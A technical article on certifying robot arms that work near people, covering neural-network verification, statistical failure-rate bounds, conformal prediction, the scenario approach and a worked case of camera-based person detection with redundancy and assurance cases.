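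Training a network to be easier to verify can lower its accuracy. One classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, but verifiers could prove for only 66.0% that the label was correct and would stay the same if pixels changed by up to two levels in 255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to eight levels, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN reached no result within 1,000 seconds in 5% of 60,000 checks.

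Verifiers contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The number of such answers ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an unfinished newcomer. The organisers eventually want tools to supply a proof that separate software can check, which would also help a certification body.

### Nobody can define a person in pixels

A verifier needs an exact description of the inputs and the correct outputs. The requirement "detect every person" is vague, and no known formula expresses it as a condition on the pixels of a camera image.

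The image problems in the competition avoid the difficulty by starting from labelled pictures. In one, an object detector has to keep finding the same object when the pixels change slightly. Like any local robustness result, a proof of this covers only small changes to the chosen picture, so it doesn't show that the detector finds people in general.

Another approach replaces the missing definition with a second network. In one benchmark, an image generator receives a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The network being verified then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier only has to cover ranges of five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images the generator can draw, which may not include a vehicle half hidden behind another.

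The best reply to this objection is to leave the camera network out of the proof and verify only a small safety layer. But if that layer gets the person's position from a trained camera system instead of a rated sensor, the proof still depends on the undefined word "person", because it assumes a limit on the error in measuring that person's position.

### Crude models of people and contact

Thumm and Althoff assumed in 2022 that people move at up to 2 m/s, whereas SARA shield assumes 1.6 m/s. Both cite the same 2010 standard. In the braking example, a person moving at 2 m/s covers 0.40 m while the arm stops, which uses up the 8 cm margin. The proof for 1.6 m/s is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't apply to a person moving this fast.

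Engineers can respond by choosing a more cautious limit. With a delay of 0.1 s and a position error of 5 cm, the arm in the example needs 0.73 m for a person moving at 1.6 m/s and 0.85 m for one moving at 2 m/s. Covering the faster movement therefore takes only 12 cm more. But giving every assumption its own margin can severely restrict the arm's work, as with the fixed stopping zone, which let the arm complete only 6.8% of its path.

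Contact is harder to model than walking. Thumm and colleagues criticise the contact model in the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, which assumes that half the robot's mass hits the person. They cite experiments showing that this assumption is wrong and that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at 0.25 m/s.

Their own limits also rest on uncertain assumptions. For sharp tools, they assume that human skin behaves like the skin of dewclaws, the small extra toes of animals such as pigs. They allow an edged tool to hit a hand with up to 0.375 joules if the hand can move away, but only 0.02 joules if it is trapped. If the moving mass is 4.3 kg, as in one of their tests, these limits correspond to about 0.42 m/s and 0.10 m/s. Mistaking a trapped hand for a free one would allow the arm to move at more than four times the correct speed limit.

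To check whether a body part could be trapped, the software uses body sizes that 95% of people do not exceed, so someone has to enter information about larger people. It also assumes that people don't actively move into a painful contact, but a worker who hasn't noticed the arm could easily do so. If the worker reaches for a part at 1.6 m/s while the arm approaches at 0.42 m/s, the impact has about 23 times the energy it would have if only the arm were moving.

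Some methods do not cover moving people. *X-Safe* (2026) gives probabilistic guarantees that an arm will avoid collisions, but only in surroundings that barely move.

### Learning the proof and checking it afterwards

Finding a good barrier function by hand is difficult for a complicated robot. Researchers can instead train a neural network to act as the barrier function, then use a verifier to check it in every state within stated limits. Errors in training do no harm if the verifier works correctly, because it rejects a faulty barrier function.

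Problem size is again the limit. Ladner and colleagues describe certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. A six-joint arm has 12 if the model includes the position and speed of each joint, and adding a person's position and speed increases the number further. The verifier also needs a model of how the robot moves. In one benchmark, this is a small network trained to imitate a flying drone, so the proof applies only to that model, and engineers still have to show how closely the real drone matches it.

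For robot arms near people, the reachability shield is currently the more practical choice because it has to verify only a short braking movement in each cycle. Thumm and colleagues call SARA shield "certifiable" because it accounts for delays and measurement errors. That is too strong a claim for the complete safety function, because an assessor would also need a failure rate for the computer that runs the checks, a guaranteed upper limit on how long the checks take, and evidence that the sensor locates every person within the assumed error. A motion-tracking system located people in the laboratory, but a factory would need a sensor that reliably locates anyone who walks in.

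## Certifying from data: tests, sample sizes and statistical guarantees

If a trained camera system locates people for the safety layer, engineers have to estimate its errors from tests or operating records. How much data they need depends on how rare a dangerous failure has to be.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a safety function fails dangerously at a constant rate λ per hour, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability of n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). Engineers can reject any rate for which this probability is below 5%, because such a rate would probably have produced a failure by then. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies

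e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n failure-free hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below one failure per million hours, the maximum for PL d, takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 robot-years. Showing a rate below one per ten million hours, the maximum for PL e, takes ten times as long.

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, has an annex with the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table, which gives 30 million failure-free hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence and 46 million at 99%. These figures are based on the strict end of the SIL 2 range, so the first is ten times the 3 million hours calculated above.

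A single failure raises the factor from 3.0 to 4.7, so the engineers would need 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million. A system with a true failure rate of one in ten million hours, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million hours.

### From hours to entries

At ten entries an hour, a person detector may miss at most one entry in ten million to stay within the limit for PL d. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 30 million entries without a miss to show this, which would take 57 years if they staged one every minute, day and night.

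The IEC table also lists a much lower figure of 3,000 failure-free demands for SIL 2, but only for functions needed no more than once a year. That figure doesn't apply to this robot cell, which has 87,600 entries a year.

Most robot experiments are far too small for claims of this kind. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Telling a robot model that succeeds 70% of the time apart from one that succeeds 60% takes about 356 trials of each. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 hardware trials per task and condition.

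The test method in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the effort of a comparison by up to 70% by stopping as soon as the result is clear and giving credit for partial progress. But engineers who want to show that misses are rare can't stop early, because each further entry without a miss adds to the evidence they need.

### Why successive images are not separate tests

A camera that takes 30 images a second records 30 million images in less than 12 days, but these do not replace 57 years of staged entries, because successive images are nearly identical. If a worker is in view for three seconds and the detector misses them because their overalls blend in with the floor, it will probably miss them in all 90 images, so those images are closer to one test than to 90.

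Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by

L = 1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

where ρₖ is the correlation between failures k images apart. If the correlation is 0.98 between neighbouring images and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, L is 99. The 30 million images then count as about 300,000.

Even that can overstate the evidence, because the same people return every day. A year of video of 20 workers is still evidence about only 20 people. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* argues that a claim about how a robot hand performs on unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the testers used, however often they repeated each trial.

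Failures can also cluster because an error corrupts a program's internal state or because its surroundings become steadily more difficult, two examples given by Salako and Zhao (2022) in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They found that wrongly assuming that test results are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a claim too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a run with no failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few, because isolated failures suggest that failures don't cluster.

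### The 1993 argument against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 explain why tests alone can't establish very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running ten copies would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

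They also examined a shortcut, in which testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the aircraft target would require 23 fixes, and finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after watching a system run without failure for t₀ hours. Without any prior knowledge, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

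t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a 1% chance of running another 100,000. A good development process adds only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, similar reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next. The remaining 8% chance that it fails is far too high to support a claim of one failure in a million hours.

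This argument is weaker for robots than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and PL d lies just outside that range. A laboratory can't collect 342 robot-years of operation, but 1,000 identical cells running round the clock can in 125 days. The same cells would need 3.4 years to test against the upper limit of PL e, and nobody could change the software during that time.

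Daniels and Tudor reject the idea of a software failure rate. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without an error, and fails on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies started together would all fail that day, so running them in parallel would not reveal the fault any sooner. For a camera system, the equivalent might be low winter sun, which 125 summer days would never include. This is a good reason to collect records over a full year and in many places, but a count under declared conditions still has value.

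### Prior evidence

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and knowledge of the design could reduce the amount of testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious way to use it. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. After n failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is below the required limit p is at least

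θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

where θ is the initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues count miles instead of hours. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the usual calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If that confidence is only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million.

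The same formula applies to a robot with a limit of one failure in a million hours and a design goal a hundred times lower. Engineers who are initially 90% confident that the robot meets the design goal need about 750,000 failure-free hours (86 robot-years), while those who are only 10% confident need 5.2 million (593 robot-years).

Strong prior evidence thus cuts testing by about three quarters, but it is hard to see where the 90% would come from for a trained detector. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing this confidence from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. A laser scanner is such a subsystem, but it can't provide this confidence if the detector has replaced it.

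### Fleet records

Waymo's taxi fleet had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by December 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That is still less than the 275 million fatality-free miles in the usual calculation. Insurance claims are more common than deaths, so far fewer miles are needed to compare their rates. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population.

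*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such comparisons are possible only for operators that publish their mileage. Public accident records for robots have the same gap, since they don't show how many hours people spent near the machines.

A robot maker could collect those hours from its own fleet, but it would have to record every miss, and a detector can overlook a worker without anyone noticing if the arm is elsewhere. If one miss in 50 leads to an injury, three million hours without an injury would support a limit of only one miss in 20,000 hours. The maker would get better data by running the camera system alongside a laser scanner that still protects people, and logging every entry that the scanner detects and the camera misses.

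### Near misses and extremes

Counting near misses instead of injuries gives more data but can be misleading. Companies testing self-driving cars record how often a human driver takes over, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a decline in this number does not prove that the car is safer. Drivers sometimes intervene needlessly and sometimes overlook a danger, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. A company judged by the number also has an incentive to reduce interventions rather than accidents.

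*Extreme value theory* estimates the frequency of collisions from near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes its use in road traffic, where researchers fit a curve to the most dangerous values of a measure such as the time left before a collision, then extend the curve to the point of collision.

In a robot cell, the measure could be the gap between the person and the arm when the arm stops. Suppose that in 100,000 entries the gap was below 30 cm in 1,000 cases, below 20 cm in 100 and below 10 cm in 10. If this pattern continues, the gap will shrink to zero about once in 100,000 entries.

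This estimate covers collisions that develop gradually, for example because someone walks fast or the brakes are worn. When the system fails to detect someone, the arm doesn't stop at all, rather than stopping slightly closer to them. Data on successful stops therefore provide almost no information about missed detections.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for reducing road tests of driver assistance and automated driving systems. It found that several had potential, but all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road tests.

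### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's single answer into a range that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a camera system estimates the position of a worker's hand. Engineers take 999 independent images not used in training, measure the error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 99% coverage, they use the error in position 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990 on the list. If that error is 12 cm, the safety layer assumes the hand could be anywhere within 12 cm of the estimate.

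The next hand has at least a 99% probability of being within this range, even if the model is poor. A poor model produces a wide range, which makes the robot stop more often.

*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) explains that the guarantee needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed and holds for a limited number of examples. But it does require the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing systematic sets the new image apart from the 999.

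Conformal prediction needs at least 1/ε − 1 calibration examples for a miss probability of ε, which is 9,999 for 99.99% coverage and about 10 million for one miss in ten million. It therefore requires large samples, as the zero-failure bound does.

### A camera system with a figure for PL d

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to supply camera data to SARA shield, the reachability method for arms near people. Their system estimates the positions of 13 of a person's joints, predicts how they will move over the next 0.4 seconds, and puts a region calibrated to 99.99% coverage around each predicted position.

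The main test used a public dataset of recorded human movement, with five people's recordings for training, half of a sixth person's for calibration, and a seventh person's for testing. The table compares ways of setting the regions, with the limits on dangerous failures calculated at 99.999% confidence.

| Method | Median volume of a region (m³) | Limit on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
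| Assume that people can move at 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal prediction, one threshold for all joints and times | 0.413 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Conformal prediction, separate thresholds | 0.090 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The model's own error estimates, uncalibrated | 0.011 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The model's own error estimates were far too optimistic, but calibration with separate conformal thresholds brought the figure just below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶. The resulting regions were 7.6 times smaller than those based on a fixed walking speed, so the robot would have to stop less often.

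The figure of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, however, relies on failed predictions from only one person. Thumm and colleagues first estimated that at most 1.3% of predictions leave any joint outside its region. They corrected this estimate for the overlap between successive predictions, which share 49 of their 50 input poses. They then placed the 436 failed predictions at random positions around a simulated arm 265 billion times, and found four cases in which the shield would have allowed a dangerous contact. All 265 billion placements reuse the same 436 failures, so they provide no evidence about anyone else.

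The figure also assumes someone is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. At 23 minutes an hour, the limit would be roughly ten times higher, which corresponds to PL b. The test person's joints also lay outside their regions 1.6 times in 10,000, although the calibration target was one in 10,000. The change of person alone may have weakened the guarantee.

Thumm and colleagues call the result "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. Their system has a single channel, with no backup hardware. They also assume that exactly one person is present throughout, and defer handling people who enter or leave to future work. In the casting cell, the main task is detecting that someone has entered.

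Each prediction takes about 66 milliseconds on a powerful computer, and checks for unfamiliar inputs account for about two thirds of this. If the arm and a person approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 17 cm during each prediction. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

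### Alarms for failing robot models

Researchers also use conformal prediction to detect when a vision-language-action model is about to fail. *FailureSpot* (2026) calculates a failure score at each moment and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold calibrated on successful runs. This limits false alarms, because a new successful run of the same kind will rarely cross the threshold, but it does not guarantee that a failing run will trigger the alarm.

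The share of failures an alarm catches can be measured only on runs that fail. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) evaluated its detectors on six real tasks with roughly 80 runs per robot model. Even if 80 runs had failed and an alarm had caught every failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share it misses would be 3.7%. Such an alarm can save castings and reduce jams, but this evidence is far too weak to justify relying on it to protect people.

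### The scenario approach

Engineers can also use data to choose the settings of a safety layer. The *scenario approach* puts an upper bound on how often these settings will fail in new situations. Suppose an engineer wants the arm to move as fast as possible in each of ten zones of the cell. Each recorded entry by a worker is a scenario, and it rules out speeds at which the arm could not have stopped in time. For each zone, the engineer chooses the highest speed that would have been safe in every recorded entry.

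*From Global to Local* (2026) gives this formula for the number of scenarios:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability that a new entry violates the safety condition, β is the probability that the guarantee itself is wrong, and d is the number of values the engineer chooses. For ε = 0.001, β = one in a million and d = 10,

N ≥ 2,000 × (13.8 + 10) ≈ 47,600

At ten entries an hour, one cell would record this many in about six and a half months. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the number grows only logarithmically with the required confidence but in direct proportion to 1/ε. It rises to about 61,400 if β is reduced to one in a billion, and to 476 million if ε is reduced to one in ten million.

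If the engineer had fixed the ten speeds before seeing the data, about 13,800 entries without a violation would have supported the same claim. The other 33,800 are needed because the engineer chose the speeds using the same data that support them.

The guarantee requires independent samples from the conditions of use. The problem must also be convex and have a single best solution (*Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, 2025). In a convex problem, any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Choosing speed limits can be a convex problem, but choosing the millions of parameters in a neural network generally is not. The scenario approach can therefore help to set speeds and distances around a trained detector, but it can't certify the detector. The approach also needs accurate records of where people were, ideally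 from a different sensor.

### What breaks the guarantees

Distribution shift can make any of these results irrelevant, and the calculation will not show it. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a monitor for a real robot correctly identified the failure type in 54.3% of cases on familiar tasks but only 21.7% on new ones, where guessing would give 20%. *SAFECAST* (2026) includes deliberately altered scenes in training and calibration to make alarms more robust. This can help only if the alterations resemble later changes in the factory.

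Engineers can sometimes reuse old data when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has driven through winter and will now drive through summer in the same city. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less evidence.

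Coverage, like a miss rate, is an average, so it can be high even when some people are poorly protected. Suppose one entry in 100 involves someone carrying a large box, and the detector misses 1% of these people but nobody else. Its overall miss rate is one in 10,000, so a claim of 99.99% coverage is correct. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 people with boxes, engineers would need 3,000 such entries without a miss. With ten entries of all kinds an hour, collecting that many from ordinary operation in one cell would take 3.4 years, so it makes sense to stage them and report the result separately.

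Reusing a test set can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a detector, each of which misses one person in 1,000. Each version has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 approaches without a miss. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version would pass. Testing all 20 on the same images makes their results more alike and lowers this probability, but the bias remains. The developer can keep a final test set that nobody uses for tuning, or double the test to about 6,000 approaches to allow for 20 attempts.

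The industry has not agreed on what makes a good dataset for a safety function. The programme for a 2025 workshop, Fraunhofer IFF's *European Robotics Forum* (2025), suggested data as a possible third pillar of safety functions, alongside hardware and software. A year later, engineers from SICK, ABB and Fraunhofer IFF led another workshop, and its programme, Fraunhofer IFF's *European Robotics Forum* (2026), still listed dataset requirements and ways to judge data reliability as topics for discussion.

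Finally, a model update can force the developer to start collecting data again. Daniels and Tudor argue that any software change does this unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is reasonable even for a bug fix, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version would need after a partial reset. If the old version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The new version has to rely on the comparison with its predecessor, whereas the old one started with 90% confidence in its own design.

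For robots, this limits how often a maker can retrain a model whose safety claim rests on operating records. If a maker with 1,000 cells in operation retrains the detector every three months and can't carry over the earlier data, it will never complete the 125-day count for PL d.

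## A worked case: detecting people with a trained camera system

Suppose the factory replaces the casting cell's laser scanner with cameras and a trained model, so that the arm stops for people but keeps working when a driverless vehicle brings new castings. The model now performs the safety function, and if it misses someone, nothing else stops the arm.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, describes a very similar case, in which a fixed robot arm shares a production hall with trained workers and automated guided vehicles (AGVs) that carry goods. The arm has to stop for a person and ignore an AGV. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, the institute is building a prototype with three zones. The arm runs at full speed while people stay in the first, slows when someone enters the second and stops when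 someone enters the third.

### A life cycle borrowed from cars

Machinery standards contained no procedure for developing a trained detector, so the team turned to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends two older automotive standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a crouching worker although no part has failed. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI model and the AI system as a whole, while conventional parts, such as an ordinary program that prepares the images, stay under ISO 26262.

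Kurzidem and colleagues reduce the life cycle to five steps:

1. Derive safety requirements for the model.
2. Specify and collect data.
3. Choose the model and the system around it.
4. Measure performance.
5. Find ways to deal with the weaknesses.

Developers repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. Nobody can define a person exactly at the start, so the training data serve as the specification, which developers need to improve with each round. Weaknesses found in operation also lead to new requirements, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

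ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass mark. ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements for such varied uses and relies on an argument written for each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the document for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. That translation is also missing in the robot case. Kurzidem and colleagues found it difficult and advise starting with incomplete requirements.

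### Conditions of use and data

The Fraunhofer team sorted its conditions of use into the environment (such as dust, light and temperature), things that move, and the layout of the hall. Each entry has limits, such as a maximum speed of 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for arm and leg movements. Each entry also determines what data the team needs. If workers may carry objects, for example, the dataset needs pictures of people half hidden behind boxes.

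The team mounted three cameras on the ceiling, recorded colour and depth images, and looked for situations in which common detectors perform poorly. Whenever it found one, it recorded more examples.

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) give more detail on data records and training in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor thesis written at Chalmers University of Technology with the Swedish research institute RISE. Their camera unlocks a gate when it recognises an authorised person, rather than stopping a robot, so the dangerous error is letting in a stranger. For each property the dataset should have, they listed the flaw that could endanger someone, a measurable target and a countermeasure. They stored every image with its label, time, dataset version and a checksum that reveals later changes.

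A small neural network trained on 70% of 1,800 images classified about 97% of the test images correctly, averaged over five runs. The test set was 10% of the images, and the other 20% were used to monitor the training. Removing colour or cropping the images to the face made little difference, but doing both lowered accuracy to 86%.

The 97% is weak evidence of safety. All the images come from the same collection, which shows only three people. About 30 test images belonged to the "unknown" class, which includes backgrounds, objects and noise. Even if the network had rejected all 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false acceptance rate would be about 10%, ten times the target of 1%. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson acknowledge that visitors, children and contractors are poorly represented and that they had no independent test set.

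### One person in four, and nine images

Kurzidem and colleagues set a target of PL b for their detector, or fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They based this target on ISO 13849-1 and IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people. ISO 10218 requires most industrial robots to meet PL d, or fewer than one dangerous failure in 1,000,000 hours.

The team's 2,520 test images contained 7,532 labelled people, and the detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25%. The miss rate would probably be lower in ordinary operation because the team had included many difficult examples, but the test can't show how much lower.

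The white paper then considers combining several images. If the detector misses a person in 25.18% of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing the person in n consecutive images is 0.2518ⁿ. This falls below 0.00001 at n = 9, so the team concludes that nine consecutive images would meet the target under that assumption.

This calculation compares a probability per person with a failure rate per hour. At ten entries an hour, nine images would give about four dangerous failures in 100,000 hours, which is only PL a. The assumption that the images are independent is a bigger problem. It implies that, at the same entry rate, a detector that misses every fourth person would reach PL d with 12 images and PL e, the highest performance level, with 14, which is less than half a second of video.

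In reality, a person tying a shoe looks almost the same in nine successive images. If one entry in 100 involves someone the detector can't recognise at all, it misses at least one entry in 100, however many images it combines. The detector also has to wait for the images. At 30 a second, the ninth comes 0.27 s after the first, and in that time an arm and a person approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s get 0.69 m closer.

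Kurzidem and colleagues state the independence condition themselves, and their own error analysis shows that it doesn't hold.

### Who the detector misses

The team found three groups of dangerous misses. The last column gives a case that could still get past each countermeasure.

| Group | Example | Countermeasure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden people | A worker behind a large box | Three cameras at different angles | Something blocks all three views |
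| Unusual postures | Someone crouching or lying down | Conventional motion detection | Someone lies still |
| Unusual appearance | A fire protection suit | Motion detection, more varied training images | Someone in unfamiliar clothing stands still |

Motion detection is a sensible addition because it doesn't depend on what a person looks like. But both methods can miss a worker who has collapsed beside the arm and can't step aside, because that person is motionless and in an unusual posture.

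AGVs also move, so if every movement stops the arm, the factory loses the benefit of telling people from vehicles. But if the system ignores movement it attributes to an AGV, it may also ignore a person walking close behind one.

The position of a detection also matters. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates false detections with nobody nearby from those close to a real person but in the wrong place. Near a robot, the first kind causes a needless stop, while the second can place a worker in the slow zone when they are already in the stop zone. A single average score doesn't show these differences, so Kurzidem and colleagues recommend reporting the numbers of misses and false alarms.

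### Monitoring unfamiliar images and daily operation

A runtime monitor can stop the arm when the images no longer resemble the training data. NVIDIA includes one in its safety platform, Halos for Robotics. The monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar conditions such as dimmed lights. When it detects a problem, the system switches to a safe operating state.

This works best for changes that affect the whole image. One worker in new overalls changes only a small part of it, so the monitor may not detect anything unusual. The Chalmers gate uses a simpler rule and stays locked unless the network is at least 95% confident. That helps when the network is unsure, but not when it is wrong with high confidence.

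Another kind of monitor checks the detector's output against fixed rules. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one that records each violation so that developers can improve the model. In the casting cell, one rule could be that a person can't vanish from the middle of the floor. The arm would then stop if the detector lost track of someone there, but the rule wouldn't protect a person the detector never found.

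Records from operation have a similar gap. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson first stored every recognition attempt, but there were more than ten a second and the database grew too fast, so they kept only those that the network classed as authorised. This is reasonable for a gate, because the records still include every stranger the system lets in. But a person detector that stored only its detections would leave out every miss. The factory needs a second sensor, or people who review samples of the video, to find these misses.

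### Why two detectors do not miss one in a million

If a detector has a miss rate of one in 1,000, adding a second with the same rate lowers the combined miss rate to one in a million only if the two detectors' misses are independent.

Multiplying the two detectors' overall miss rates gives the wrong answer if some people are harder to detect than others. Suppose one in 100 people entering the area is hard to detect, and each detector misses 10% of these people and none of the others. Each detector then misses one person in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within the hard-to-detect group, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of that group, or one person in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the rate of one in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplication.

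Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe the effect with the correlation ρ between the two detectors' errors. If each misses a share p, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both detectors miss about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
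| 0.57 | 1 in 1,750 |
| 0.74 | 1 in 1,350 |

The last two values are the lowest and highest average correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between pairs of networks classifying handwritten letters or small photographs. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, while giving them different architectures hardly changed it. A special training method could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks worse.

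These networks got between 9% and 34% of the images wrong, far more than any usable person detector would, so the correlations may not carry over to a factory. But a developer who claims a lower correlation has to prove it, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. Demonstrating a rate of one miss in a million takes roughly 3 million entries. Developers can also count joint misses directly. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines a measure based on the share of errors common to all detectors.

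Separate hardware removes some shared causes of failure. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes a system for driverless freight trains whose two channels have different cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. The paper also proposes a statistical test of whether the two recognition programs make errors independently. Fog, snow and sandstorms can still make both channels fail, so the system has to detect these conditions separately. Using different types of sensor also helps, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before a vehicle combines it.

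In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif tested redundancy around a real robot that hands parcels to a worker, using five cameras and three detectors of different designs. The detectors found 99.6%, 99.3% and 100% of the people in 1,100 labelled images. Stopping the robot whenever the detectors disagreed would have halted it in 21% of the images. Treating every position proposed by any detector as occupied led to fewer direct stops, but about 12% of the proposed joint positions were more than half a metre from a real joint.

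Bermuth and colleagues report that the combined system detected people with 100% reliability over this short period. However, the images show only ten people, in short sequences of similar pictures. A system that failed on one person in ten would still detect everyone in a random group of ten about 35% of the time. Stopping when the detectors disagree also has no effect if all three miss the same person, because they then all report an empty floor.

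The researchers place their system in Category B, the lowest, because the three detectors feed a single channel and the distance check has no backup. They leave proof of long-term reliability to later work.

### A short assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson set theirs out in a table. The main goal is that the system is acceptably safe in its conditions of use, and the goals below it cover the control logic, the model's reliability, the dataset, testing and the remaining risks. The table makes weak points easy to find. For instance, the goal for the model's reliability depends on the 97% accuracy for three people.

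For the casting cell, the main claim could be that the arm strikes nobody who enters under the declared conditions. Four narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Method | Statement | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Proof | The arm stops before contact if the system locates the person within 5 cm and reacts within 0.1 s | Nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s |
| Detection | Statistics | The system misses fewer than one person in 1,000 in each listed group, with 95% confidence | Real entries resemble the staged ones |
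| Search | Simulation | A search through combinations of light, posture and obstacles finds no further kind of miss | The detector reacts to simulated people as it does to real ones |
| Fallback | Architecture | A failed camera, frozen image or late result stops the arm | The safety controller notices each of these faults |

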